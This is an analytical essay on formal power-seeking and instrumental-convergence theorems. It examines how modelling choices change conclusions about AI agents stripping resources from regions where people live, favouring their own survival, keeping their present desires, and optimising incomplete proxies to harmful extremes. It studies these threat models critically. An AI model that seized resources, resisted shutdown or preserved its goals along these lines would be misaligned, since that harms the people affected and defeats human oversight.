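An agent will act as before if its final goal and the physical facts stay the same and only the modeller's description of the world changes. If a theorem about the agent then no longer applies, or supports a weaker conclusion, it depended partly on the description. The modeller can split one state into several that the agent values equally, move the boundary between two regions, or let outcomes record how the agent reached them. Splitting states poses little problem for resource-based arguments, but the other two changes are more serious.

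### Splitting states the agent values equally

In the example of the hill and the yard, suppose the yard has a weathervane and the modeller starts recording which of four directions it points in. The yard now has four times as many states, but the agent still cares only about the number of bells. Theorem 2 compares the best results the agent can get in the yard with and without the hill's metal. Those results are still two bells and one bell, so every best strategy still mines the hill. Theorem 3 also uses the difference in value between the hill's best and worst states, and adding states of equal value can't change that difference either.

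The Bit Universe already contains many such copies. A region of four bits has 81 states, because each bit can be 0, 1 or X, but only five levels of utility, because the agent cares only about the number of 1s. A coarser description that listed only the number of bits of each kind would have 15 states. Under either description, the agent in the earlier example burns region h when wₕ < wₐ/2.

A count of outcomes changes much more easily when the outcomes are described differently, as the left-or-right choice and Thorstad's Dreamland example showed. The multi-region theorems never count states, so they can treat the copies as equally valuable, which a counting argument can't do without giving up the count.

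Inclusion, Tarsney's simplest ranking of positions, also still holds if an agent with the extra resource can produce the same mixture of copies as an agent without it. Interiority fails more easily. In the earlier example, money let an agent raise the probability of A, B or C from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose the modeller splits C into two outcomes according to the result of a coin toss that the agent can't influence. Every available lottery then gives these two outcomes equal probability, so the set of available lotteries has no interior, with or without the money.

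The finer description also allows a goal that the old one couldn't express. An agent might value C with heads at 1, C with tails at 0, and A and B at 0.5 each. Every lottery is then worth 0.5 to it, so money adds nothing. An agent that values both versions of C equally gains exactly as much from money as before. The result therefore still holds for each of the old goals, but not for every goal the finer description can express. Tarsney accepts a similar limit on absolute power, which is arguably impossible if outcomes are described finely enough.

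### Moving the boundary of a region

Suppose a pond beside the hill has room for five fish. The agent values each fish at 1, and mining doesn't affect the fish. If the hill and the pond are separate regions, the agent is indifferent to the hill, and Theorem 2 implies that the agent will mine.

Suppose the modeller treats the hill and the pond as one region. The agent isn't indifferent to this region, because its value ranges from 0 to 5 depending on the number of fish, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. Theorem 3 requires the gain elsewhere to be greater than 5, but the metal is worth only one extra bell. Neither theorem now implies that the agent will mine, although it still will, for the same reason as before.

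Even listing a state that never occurs can have this effect. Theorem 3 compares the best and worst states on a region's list, whether or not the agent could bring them about. If the modeller adds to the list an erupting hill that the agent would value at −10, the theorem requires a gain of more than 10 elsewhere.

Where we draw the boundary of the region that people live in raises the same problem. An agent that cares only about sunspots is indifferent to Earth but not to the solar system. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, cares about every region that could contain one, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover what it would take from Earth. People might still have reason to fear this agent, since Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent with preferences about a region to interfere heavily there. But it would be turning Earth into what it wants rather than taking resources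 to use elsewhere.

One possible solution is to divide the world as finely as the model allows, provided that the parts don't directly affect each other and the agent's utility for the whole is the sum of its utilities for the parts. The hill and the pond meet both conditions, so this rule would keep them separate. In the real world, however, some physical influence crosses every boundary. A strict application of the rule would therefore leave a single region, and the agent would have nowhere else to use what it took. Ignoring weak influences gives a more useful division, but somebody has to decide which ones are weak enough to ignore.

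A simpler claim doesn't depend on where the boundaries are drawn. If the best outcome the agent can reach with the hill's metal is better than the best it can reach without it, every best strategy uses some of the metal. But this claim adds little to the observation that the metal is useful. The division into regions makes Theorem 2 more informative, because an agent that is indifferent to the hill can ignore any damage there. Once the boundary moves, the modeller has to weigh that damage against the gain from the metal.

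### Goals that compare regions

Some goals don't fit the multi-region model under any division that keeps the relevant regions apart. Suppose there are two yards, each with either no bell or one, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If this utility were a sum of one term per yard, the two matching states and the two mismatched states would have the same total:

U(0,0) + U(1,1) = U₁(0) + U₁(1) + U₂(0) + U₂(1) = U(0,1) + U(1,0)

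The matching states have a total of 2 and the mismatched states a total of 0. The modeller can represent this goal only by merging the two yards into one region.

A goal can link the yard to the hill in the same way. An agent might want the number of bells to equal the number of loads of metal left in the ground. With three steps, it could melt its bell for a drill and mine both loads, leaving no bells and no metal in the ground. This agent would strip the hill but have no use for the metal. If an agent wanted no two regions to be alike, the modeller would have to merge the whole world into one region.

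The argument that a larger stock is never worse still holds for goals like these, because the copying argument works for any utility function over final states. Only the theorems about taking resources from a region the agent cares little or nothing about require the utility function to be a sum.

### Outcomes that record how they came about

The copying argument assumes that an agent with the extra resource can reach the same outcomes as one without it. Suppose an agent can get only outcome A without the resource, but either A or B with it. The assumption holds, so taking the resource is never worse. If the utilities of A and B are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, half of all agents prefer B and take the resource. The other half prefer A, which they can get either way, and choose at random. The probability of taking the resource is therefore 3/4.

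Now suppose each outcome includes whether the agent took the resource. The three outcomes are then A without the resource, A with it, and B with it. The two options no longer share any outcomes, so we can't rank them by inclusion. If all three utilities are independent, the probability of taking the resource is 2/3, as in the earlier choice between one outcome and two. Splitting "A without the resource" into four outcomes that the agent can choose among would reduce it to 1/3. The argument from resources has become another counting argument, because the probability depends on how many outcomes each option contains.

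Independence is an extreme assumption here, because many goals would hardly distinguish between getting A with the resource and getting A without it. If the difference is tiny, agents that prefer B still take the resource, and agents that prefer A are equally likely to take it or leave it. The probability of taking the resource then returns to almost 3/4.

Tarsney briefly considers agents with preferences about their own actions, including an aversion to seeking power. Such preferences rule out absolute convergence, since an agent might dislike any given action strongly enough to avoid it. But if we know nothing about the agent's goals, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so weaker forms of convergence may survive.

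In the money example, an agent that values only outcome A gains 0.3 from having money. Suppose it also likes or dislikes taking money by an amount d, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. It takes the money if 0.3 + d is positive, which has a probability of 65%. If d could only be between −0.1 and 0.1, the agent would always take the money. So the strength of the convergence depends on how much agents care about means compared with ends.

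The multi-region model can include a mild preference of this kind. A mined hill contains less metal than an untouched one, so the hill's state already shows whether the agent has mined it. If the agent gets an extra d for an untouched hill, Theorem 3 guarantees mining when 2 > 1 + d, that is, when d < 1.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow argues that outcomes should include information about the agent's choice or its near-term effects. In *Instrumental Divergence*, a superintelligent agent assigns a number to each "world", meaning each way things might turn out. The agent faces a small-world decision if at least one world could result from more than one act. It faces a grand-world decision if the worlds contain enough of this information that different acts never lead to the same world.

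Gallow cites Benson-Tilsen and Soares, along with Turner and colleagues, as examples of formal work that assumes small worlds. The example of the hill and the yard fits this description because the agent can finish with two loads in the hill and no bells in the yard whether it melts its bell at the first step or the second. Recording the time of melting would turn this into a grand-world decision.

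Gallow prefers grand worlds because real agents face them. An agent that most wants to calculate the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its work to put humanity's atoms to another use, and a model shouldn't rule this out in advance. Gallow also points out that many people would find it useful to be a billionaire but will never try to become one because of the time it would take. A small-world description can leave out such interruptions and demands on time.

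In a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires make any given act better than all the others (Gallow, Proposition 2). For example, the agent might value all worlds in which it performs the act equally, and all other worlds equally but less. In a small-world decision, there may be no such desire for some acts. Suppose that for each world, some act guarantees it, and that there is also a gamble that could lead to any of them. Unless the agent is indifferent between all the worlds, guaranteeing its favourite is better than gambling. But if the worlds also specify whether the agent gambled, it might prefer to gamble because it would rather not know what the future holds.

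To work out which acts are likely, Gallow assumes that the agent's desires are random. The values of different worlds are independent, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same mean. By Proposition 3, for any two acts, each is then equally likely to be better than the other. This is because the difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the worlds' values, with weights that add up to zero, and this sum is as likely to be positive as negative. The result holds in both small and grand worlds.

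Proposition 5 states that in a grand-world decision with n acts, the agent chooses each act with a probability of at least

1/2ⁿ⁻¹

Any given act has an even chance of beating each rival, and beating some of them doesn't make it less likely to beat the rest. Its chance of beating them all is therefore at least 25% when there are three acts and 12.5% when there are four. So no means can be absolutely convergent in Tarsney's sense if the agent's desires are random in this way. But the minimum shrinks quickly as the number of acts grows. With 20 acts it is one in 524,288, which is compatible with a very strong tendency to choose something else.

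Gallow's own measure of how much an act leaves to chance also depends on the description. It is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds the act could lead to. An act certain to lead to one world scores 1, and one equally likely to lead to any of four worlds scores 0.5. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision, if the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution, the higher an act's score, the more likely it is to be chosen.

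Suppose there are three acts, each of which leads to a single world for certain, so the agent chooses each with probability 1/3. The modeller then divides the first act's world into many, according to where dust settles afterwards. If chance decides among these worlds, and each has its own independent value, their average is close to the expected value. The probability of choosing the first act then falls towards 1/4, the minimum under Proposition 5, although only the modeller's description has changed. Individuation is therefore as much a problem for Gallow's results as for the results Gallow criticises.

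### More choices later

Gallow also considers agents that make a series of choices. A resolute agent selects a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and takes this into account now. Gallow finds that both are biased towards options that allow more choices later.

In one example, the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. Suppose there are five prizes and it must take the last if it has refused all the others. If the values of the prizes are independent and have the same distribution, the first is the best with probability 1/5, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. As before, this probability comes from counting outcomes. If the agent could take the first prize in ten different ways, and each had its own independent value, it would wait with probability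 4/14, or about 29%.

Gallow counts an agent as biased towards an option whenever the agent chooses it with a probability greater than 1/n, where n is the number of options. People asked to pick a number up to a billion may favour 500,000,000 but still be unlikely to pick it.

A bias towards more choices differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Gallow argues that, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. This argument depends on treating survival after one round as a different world from survival after two. If worlds differed only in whether the agent was alive at the end, the half of agents that preferred to live would take the safe option and the other half would play.

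Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent that changes its desires will certainly choose A, while one that keeps them can choose A or B. If the agent cares only about whether it gets A or B, it keeps its desires with probability 3/4. If worlds also differ by whether its desires changed, the probability is 2/3. These probabilities match those in the example where a resource adds outcome B, because in both cases one option leaves the agent with more to choose from. Gallow doesn't include acquiring resources among the biases, because it needn't lead to more choices or leave less to chance. But where it gives the agent more choices and leaves no more to chance, Gallow's framework can support the same kind of bias.

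### An action that improves later actions

Critics of a draft of Gallow's paper objected that none of its models included an action, such as acquiring resources or improving technology, that would put the agent in a better position later. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision an agent could face. Gallow saw "two competing biases" in plans that involve seeking power. There are more such plans, so one of them is more likely to be the best, but they also leave more to chance, so each one is less likely to be chosen. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger.

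One critic objected that Proposition 3 compares two complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence concerns what the best plans have in common. I think this is correct, and Gallow's example of the prizes illustrates it. Given any two plans in that game, each is equally likely to be the better one, but four of the five plans begin by waiting. Proposition 3 is therefore compatible with strong convergence on a first step.

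The same critic described a world made up of a long list of numbers, which an agent edits over a million steps. The agent can make larger edits later if it improves its technology early. The critic expected almost all random goals to favour this early improvement.

A smaller version suggests that this depends on how the random goals are chosen. Suppose the world is a single integer that starts at 0, and the agent has ten steps. At each step it can add 1, subtract 1 or do nothing. Alternatively, it can spend the first step improving its tools, after which it can change the number only by 10 at a time.

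If the agent wants to finish as close as possible to a target, and every whole number from −100 to 100 is equally likely to be the target, the probability that it improves its tools is about 88%. If the agent instead assigns an independent utility to each final number, the probability is about 47%. The agent can reach 21 different numbers without better tools, but only 19 with them.

An agent that wants 73 would rather have 70 than 10, so better tools are useful for most targets. Other critics of Gallow's draft also objected to the independence assumption, arguing that an agent should give similar worlds similar values. This seems right for many goals, and it restores much of the case that resources are useful. But it requires a judgement about which worlds are similar, and agents with different goals might judge similarity differently.

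### Goals built from features

Turner has since examined goals that depend only on certain features of the world. People who train AI systems usually reward features they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or the touchdowns a football program scores. They couldn't choose a separate reward for each of a trillion states.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left to one of two final squares or right to one of three. The squares on the left contain triangles, while those on the right contain circles and stars. If each square has an independent reward, the agent goes right with probability 3/5. If the reward depends only on the shape, with an independent reward for each shape, the agent goes right with probability 2/3. Adding 98 more triangle squares on the left would reduce the first probability to 3/103 but leave the second unchanged. So when goals depend on features, even a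 counting argument can be unaffected by duplicate states.

A description of outcomes can leave out how the agent acted. Turner finds no instrumental convergence if goals can depend on every detail of an agent's actions and observations. A dead agent's commands have no effect, but different sequences of commands still count as different histories, so there are as many ways to prefer death as to prefer survival. If goals depend only on observations, convergence is strong, because a dead agent always observes the same thing while a surviving agent can observe many different things. Turner rates convergence as moderate if goals depend on the states the agent visits.

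This is a good reply to the extreme version of the grand-world argument, in which every difference between histories matters as much as any other. It is less convincing when a goal includes features of how an outcome is reached. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Designers might want an AI system to care about such features too. Turner warns that a trained system doesn't necessarily adopt its reward function as its goal, so a list of rewarded features may not show what the system cares about.

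The results also depend on which features the modeller chooses. If the only features are whether the agent is alive or dead, goals are about equally likely to favour either, even if the agent is alive in a thousand times as many of the underlying states. In another of Turner's examples, the reward in the strategy game StarCraft II is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. The agent learns to gather as much as it can of any resource with a positive weight, and to throw its resources away if all the weights are negative. It seeks or avoids resources for their own sake, so its behaviour is no evidence that gathering them is a convergent means.

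## How many goals satisfy the theorems' conditions

Of the multi-region theorems, Theorem 2 concerns agents that are indifferent to a region and Theorem 3 concerns agents that care about it somewhat, but neither implies anything about how many agents meet its conditions. Yet immediately after proving Theorem 3, Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that if some real actions produce a surplus of useful resources, most agents "will have a strong incentive to pursue these goals".

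This conclusion requires a probability distribution over utility functions, and some natural distributions assign probability zero to the agents that the theorems cover. If the utilities of a region's states are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the probability that they are all equal is zero, so Theorem 2 applies to almost no agents. If the utilities of the four possible states of the two yards in the earlier example were drawn in the same way, the probability that utility is a sum over regions, as required, would also be zero. Tarsney's random utility functions, which assign a number to each final outcome as a whole, needn't be sums either. To reach a conclusion about most agents, we have to assume that utilities add up across regions and then choose a distribution for each region's term.

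### Random weights

In the two-region Bit Universe, the agent burns all of region h when wₕ < wₐ/2. Suppose the two weights are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For a given wₐ, the probability that wₕ falls below wₐ/2 is wₐ/2. Since wₐ is 1/2 on average, the agent burns all of h with probability 1/4.

Other distributions give other answers:

| Distribution of each weight | Probability that the agent strips h |
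|---|---|
| Uniform between 0.5 and 1 | 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 25% |
| Exponential | 33% |
| Uniform on a logarithmic scale from one millionth to 1 | 45% |

The probability that an agent strips h can't exceed one half in this world if the distribution treats the two weights alike. If an agent strips h, an agent with the two weights swapped values h more than twice as much as region a, so it leaves h alone. A comparison of reassignments, like the one Turner and colleagues use to define "most", would therefore favour leaving h alone. Stripping h is the usual outcome only if we assume that agents tend to care less about h than about other places. For example, if wₕ ranged only from 0 to 0.1 while wₐ still ranged from 0 to 1, the probability would be 90%.

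The answer also depends on where the modeller draws the boundaries between regions. Suppose we split region a into two regions of two bits, each with its own independent weight between 0 and 1. Without energy from h, the agent burns both bits in the new region it values less and uses the energy to turn both bits in the other into 1s. Energy from h would only help it turn the less valued region's bits into 1s as well, so it strips h only if wₕ is less than half that region's weight. The probability that it strips h falls from 1/4 to 1/6.

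If we cut h in two instead, the agent strips at least one half with probability 5/12 and both halves with probability 1/12. The bits and the rules for burning them are the same in every case, but the probability changes because each new region gets its own random weight. If the two halves of a region always had equal weights, the probability would stay at 1/4.

### Random utilities for every state

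Agents in the Bit Universe care only about the number of 1s. A more general approach is to give every state of every region its own utility, independent and uniform between 0 and 1, much as Gallow does with random desires. Theorem 3 then requires the gain in the outside regions to exceed the spread between the best and worst states of h. If h has N states, the expected spread is

(N − 1)/(N + 1)

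This is because N random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into N + 1 gaps of equal average length, and N − 1 of these gaps lie between the lowest point and the highest. By the same reasoning, the best of M states has an expected utility of M/(M + 1). If resources from h let the agent reach K states of an outside region, including the M it could reach already, its expected gain there is

K/(K + 1) − M/(M + 1)

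Suppose N = 9, M = 9 and K = 99. The agent can reach eleven times as many states, but its expected gain is only 0.09, while the expected spread is 0.8. For the average gain to exceed the average spread, the agent would have to gain in about nine outside regions at once. Because a token can be used in only one region at a time, h would also have to yield enough resources for all nine.

These figures are averages, and with nine outside regions about half of all agents would meet the condition of Theorem 3. But an agent can have reason to strip h without meeting that condition, because the theorem allows for the worst possible damage. Suppose that h stays in its present state if the agent takes nothing and moves to one particular other state if the agent takes its resources, and that the agent is equally likely to prefer either state. Even a small gain elsewhere then makes the agent more likely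 than not to strip h. The probability is 58% if one outside region benefits and about 95% if nine do.

This supports the claim about most agents more than Theorem 3 does, but it assumes that agents have no general tendency to prefer h as it is and that an agent can't improve h without taking anything from it. If an agent could steer h into the best of its nine states, while stripping would leave h in a random one, the agent would lose 0.4 on average by stripping h and would need gains in about five outside regions to make up for it.

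Finer descriptions can change these numbers greatly. If we divide every state into ten, and the agent can choose among the resulting states and gives each an independent utility, N and M rise to 90 and K to 990. The expected gain per region falls to 0.01, and the agent needs 98 outside regions instead of nine.

Dividing the outside regions has the opposite effect. Suppose each region consists of two independent parts, and resources from h raise the number of reachable states in each part from three to ten. The whole region then goes from nine reachable states to 100, almost the same as before. But if each part has its own utilities between 0 and 1, the expected gain is 0.32 per region, and three regions are enough. If the utilities of each part ran only from 0 to 0.5, so that the region was worth no more than before, six would be enough.

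The shape of the distribution matters just as much. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of being worth 1 to the agent and is otherwise worth 0. With the original numbers of states, the expected spread in h is now only 0.09, because h probably contains nothing the agent wants. The expected gain in an outside region is 0.54, because 99 states are much more likely than nine to include something it wants. One outside region is now more than enough on average, and about half of these agents meet the condition of Theorem 3 with just one. The number of agents the theorem covers therefore depends on how rarely they value a state, as well as on how we count states and regions.

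### Designers choose the weights

Nobody builds AI systems by drawing utility functions at random. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad points out that the weights in the Bit Universe presumably come from human designers, who could be expected to give a large weight to h, the region where people live. He thinks this would be easy to do, and that the agent would then prefer to move resources into h.

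If h has a higher weight than every other region, the agent never gains by burning a 1 in h, because doing so yields one unit of energy, which can add or save at most one 1 elsewhere. But the weight doesn't protect any bits that people want to stay 0.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about trade-offs more than goals. They support fears of catastrophe only if an agent is likely to encounter an option that takes enough from h to disempower humanity permanently, and likely to judge this option better than the alternatives. Philosophers have long debated how much one may take from some individuals, nations, generations or species to benefit others, and Thorstad thinks the model adds little to these debates. This is a fair criticism of Theorem 3, but a weaker objection to instrumental convergence, which requires only that many agents have a reason to acquire resources, even if they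 have stronger reasons not to.

Those debates have also produced ways to rule out the worst trades, including bounded utilities, risk aversion and moral constraints on action. Thorstad argues that designers could use them too, but not all of them would work in this model. In the earlier example with wₐ = 10 and wₕ = 4, burning all of h gives 40 and leaving it alone gives 36. Burning h would still score higher if a strictly increasing function mapped all such totals into the range from 0 to 1, because the model involves no chance and so only the order of the totals matters. Risk aversion makes no difference for the same reason. Limiting the value of each region could help, however. If region a could never be worth more than 20, the agent would have no use for h's energy, because it can reach 20 without it.

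Thorstad suggests that the agent estimate γ, the probability that humans would judge an act not to be a moral catastrophe. It could multiply the act's utility by γ or γ², or ignore any act for which γ is too low. Suppose γ is 0.94 for burning any part of h and 1 for leaving it alone. Multiplying by γ reduces the value of burning all of h to 37.6, which is still more than the 36 for leaving it alone. Multiplying by γ² reduces it to 35.3, so the agent leaves h alone. A large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh either penalty, but no gain could make the agent consider an act for which γ is too low.

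Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow that designers could prevent the behaviour they describe. They recommend either not building powerful maximisers or finding a goal that gives such a system the right incentives towards the places where people live. Thorstad disagrees with them about how difficult this is, arguing that anyone who thinks simple remedies would fail has to show why, and that a system clever enough to disempower humanity is unlikely to have preferences as crude as those in the Bit Universe.

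Among the formal results, Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises only those based on the model of Turner and colleagues. A footnote leaves the case against Benson-Tilsen and Soares to a longer version. The paper also considers how badly designers would have to go wrong to build a dangerous system. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerous. One way misalignment could become dangerous is "rapid swamping", Thorstad's term for a case in which the agent could achieve enough of some other goal to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. This closely resembles the condition of Theorem 3.

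Thorstad doubts that designers will make such a large mistake, partly because language models already show a good understanding of morality. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that a model can recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence about how much weight a more powerful system would give such reasons when it acts.

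### What designers leave out

A more serious problem for Thorstad's argument is that designers may leave things they value out of a system's objective. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model they first presented in 2020. The world has L attributes, and the human's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a limited resource prevents them all from being high at once. The designer gives a robot a proxy, a utility function that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

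Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that was not omitted. An omitted attribute is therefore much like a region that an agent in the multi-region model is indifferent to.

Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and the resource limit is

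2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the designer can't measure beauty and tells the system to maximise happiness, the system raises x to about 4.25 and lets y fall to 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each.

The condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that are worth at least u to the human is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, optimisation eventually leaves the human with u or less whenever an omitted attribute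 can fall low enough. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −5, the system would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, leaving total utility at about −0.7.

This result holds for every proxy that omits an attribute, so it doesn't require a probability distribution over omissions. It also explains why a designer who gives people a large weight might still fail to protect them, since the weight doesn't protect anything the objective omits.

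But Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to show that optimising the proxy will make things worse, because the omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough. It is also too strong, because it excludes any true utility function with a lower limit, and optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If nothing can be worse than −100, every state allowed by the resource limit is worth at least −100. The set of these states is unbounded, since the condition ignores the attributes' own minimum values, so it is not compact.

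Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so optimising the proxy doesn't lead to a best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and any possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than when we began. Actual Balance holds in the example if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, but not if it starts with 2 of each. It seems plausible for many things people care about, but it is an assumption about what they value and what is possible, not a result of the model.

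Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways a designer might avoid the harm. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, an improvement in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. Under further assumptions, a human can ensure progress by regularly updating the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at the time. Neth doubts that these solutions are practical, since people often use a proxy because they can't measure everything they value. Stopping the system when things get worse requires less information, but people still have to notice the decline, and the system has to let them switch it off.

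Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, further support the idea that good objectives are hard to specify. They treat the designer's true preferences as random and measure how much information about them the agent's objective contains. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of this information.

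In the Bit Universe, wₕ is a single number. But if h had 1,000 bits and people were equally likely to want any arrangement of 0s and 1s, telling the agent which one they wanted would take 1,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues' result doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, so it might not apply to Thorstad's proposal to ignore acts with a low γ. Their argument also relies on a probability distribution over both the designer's preferences and the environments the agent might face.

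### Objectives that omit nothing

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but weight those attributes differently than people do. They show that if the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, such a proxy can lead to any state in which no attribute could be raised without lowering another. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but some proxies that rise with both would still make it sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

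Cross and colleagues also consider a test that limits the proportion of states that the agent and humans value differently. If humans consider no state perfect, a difference over a single state can be enough for catastrophe. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent could agree with humans about the other three and still value the crash most. To rule this out, the test would have to limit disagreement to less than a quarter of the states. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so the limit would have to be below one in 1,024. Agreement on 99% of states is therefore less reassuring when the description distinguishes more states.

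These results show that harmful proxies exist, but they don't show that designers are likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that estimating the likelihood would require a prior distribution over proxies. One natural choice would give more weight to simpler proxies, since machine learning tends to favour simple functions. Ofer made a similar suggestion about reward functions in his exchange with Turner. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions. Cross and colleagues note that one can make the probability of any given function as high or as low as one likes by changing the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer whose programs serve as the descriptions. A definite answer would require knowing which descriptions count as simple for the training process.

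## What counts as a resource, and as more of it

Results about resources apply only once someone has decided what counts as a resource. In the multi-region model, this depends on where the modeller draws the boundaries between regions and how much each token stands for. Other definitions don't use regions or tokens, but most need a set of goals or a list of outcomes.

### A key in another region

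Suppose a shed contains the only key to a door in a nearby house. An agent values having the door open at 1 and doesn't care about the shed. If the shed and the house are separate regions, the key has to be a token. An action in the shed, TAKE, requires no tokens and returns the key. An action in the house, OPEN, requires the key. Taking the key is a free lunch, and the best result in the house is 0 without the key and 1 with it, so Theorem 2 applies and every best strategy takes a resource from the shed.

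Now suppose the modeller treats the shed and the house as one region and makes the key's location part of that region's state. TAKE moves the key from its hook to the door, and OPEN works only if the key is there. The agent makes the same movements and opens the same door, but nothing enters its stock, so every action is null and the theorems don't apply. The modeller could still represent the key as a token that leaves the region and comes back, but the model doesn't require this.

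A new boundary can also create a resource. A switch in the cellar of a house may turn on a lamp upstairs. If the cellar and the upstairs are separate regions, flipping the switch can't affect the lamp directly, because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out, regions affect each other only through the resources the agent possesses. Flipping the switch would have to return a token, say "current", which the agent then allocates to the lamp. A password that the agent learned in one region and used in another would also become a token.

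In this model, a resource is whatever carries influence from one region to another. The key is useful wherever the boundary is drawn, because an agent with the key can open the door or leave it shut, while an agent that can't get the key doesn't have that choice. Tarsney's ranking by inclusion also stays the same however the modeller divides the shed from the house. But it compares whole positions, so it doesn't identify which part of a position is the resource.

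### Large and small tokens

Suppose an agent has ten joules of energy, and each of two regions needs five joules at the same moment. If the energy comes as ten one-joule tokens, the agent can allocate five to each region. If the same ten joules come as a single token, the agent can supply only one region, because a token can't be in two regions at once.

The modeller could let a region return unused energy as a smaller token. The agent would put in the ten-joule token, use five joules and get back a five-joule token, which it could use in the other region at the next step, as long as the energy isn't needed there sooner. But this action is non-null, because the agent gets back a token that it didn't put in. If the agent put in ten one-joule tokens and got five of them back, the action would be null. The agent uses half its energy in both cases, but the action counts as producing a new resource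 only when the agent starts with the large token.

It can also be unclear which of two agents has more. Suppose one agent has tokens 1 to 5 and another has tokens 6 to 15, each worth one joule. The second agent has twice as much energy, but its stock doesn't contain the first agent's stock, so the copying argument doesn't apply unless the modeller also assumes that any joule can replace any other. That assumption is reasonable for joules, but not for drills and loads of metal.

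The definition of a non-null action also covers exchanges. An agent takes a non-null action if it trades a gold coin for a silver one, or even a hundred gold coins for a button. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe seizing resources as taking actions that increase the agent's pool, but the conclusions of their theorems require only a non-null action.

In the example of the hill and the yard, suppose a merchant on the hill offers to trade a load of metal for the drill. The agent can melt its bell, swap the drill for the metal and cast two new bells. It finishes with as many bells as if it had mined the metal, so this is one of its best strategies. The swap satisfies the conclusion of Theorem 2, although the agent never holds more than one token at a time. We would need an exchange rate between drills and metal to decide whether the swap made the agent richer, and the model doesn't contain one.

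### Five definitions

Outside the multi-region model, writers have defined resources in several ways, which differ in what somebody has to specify first:

| A resource is | Does the definition need a set of goals? | Does it need a list of outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Space, time, matter or free energy | No, but the claim that these are useful does | No |
| Anything that enlarges the set of available actions | No | No, but it needs a list of actions |
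| Anything with an opportunity cost across goals | Yes | Only to state the goals |
| The part of the present that affects distant options | Only goals that ignore nearby details | No, but it needs a division into near and far |
| Anything that tends to raise POWER | Yes, with a probability for each | Yes, as a list of states |

The list of physical resources comes from Omohundro. According to *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, such resources "could be processed to serve almost any goal". A physicist can measure a quantity of matter without knowing what anyone wants, so this definition leaves open whether resources are useful. The claim of convergence is therefore informative, but also possible to refute. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding matter and energy would delay the milk by using up time,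 which is also on the list.

The physical list leaves out many things an agent might acquire. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Computers are made of matter and run on energy, but money is useful only because other people accept it. Omohundro also expects such systems to acquire information by trading, spying or building better sensors.

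If a resource is anything that enlarges the set of available actions, then what counts as a resource depends on how we describe actions. A key adds an action if we describe the action as opening a door. But an agent without the key can make the same hand movement at the lock, so if we describe the action as that movement, the key changes only the result. We could compare results instead of actions, as Tarsney does, but we would then need a list of outcomes.

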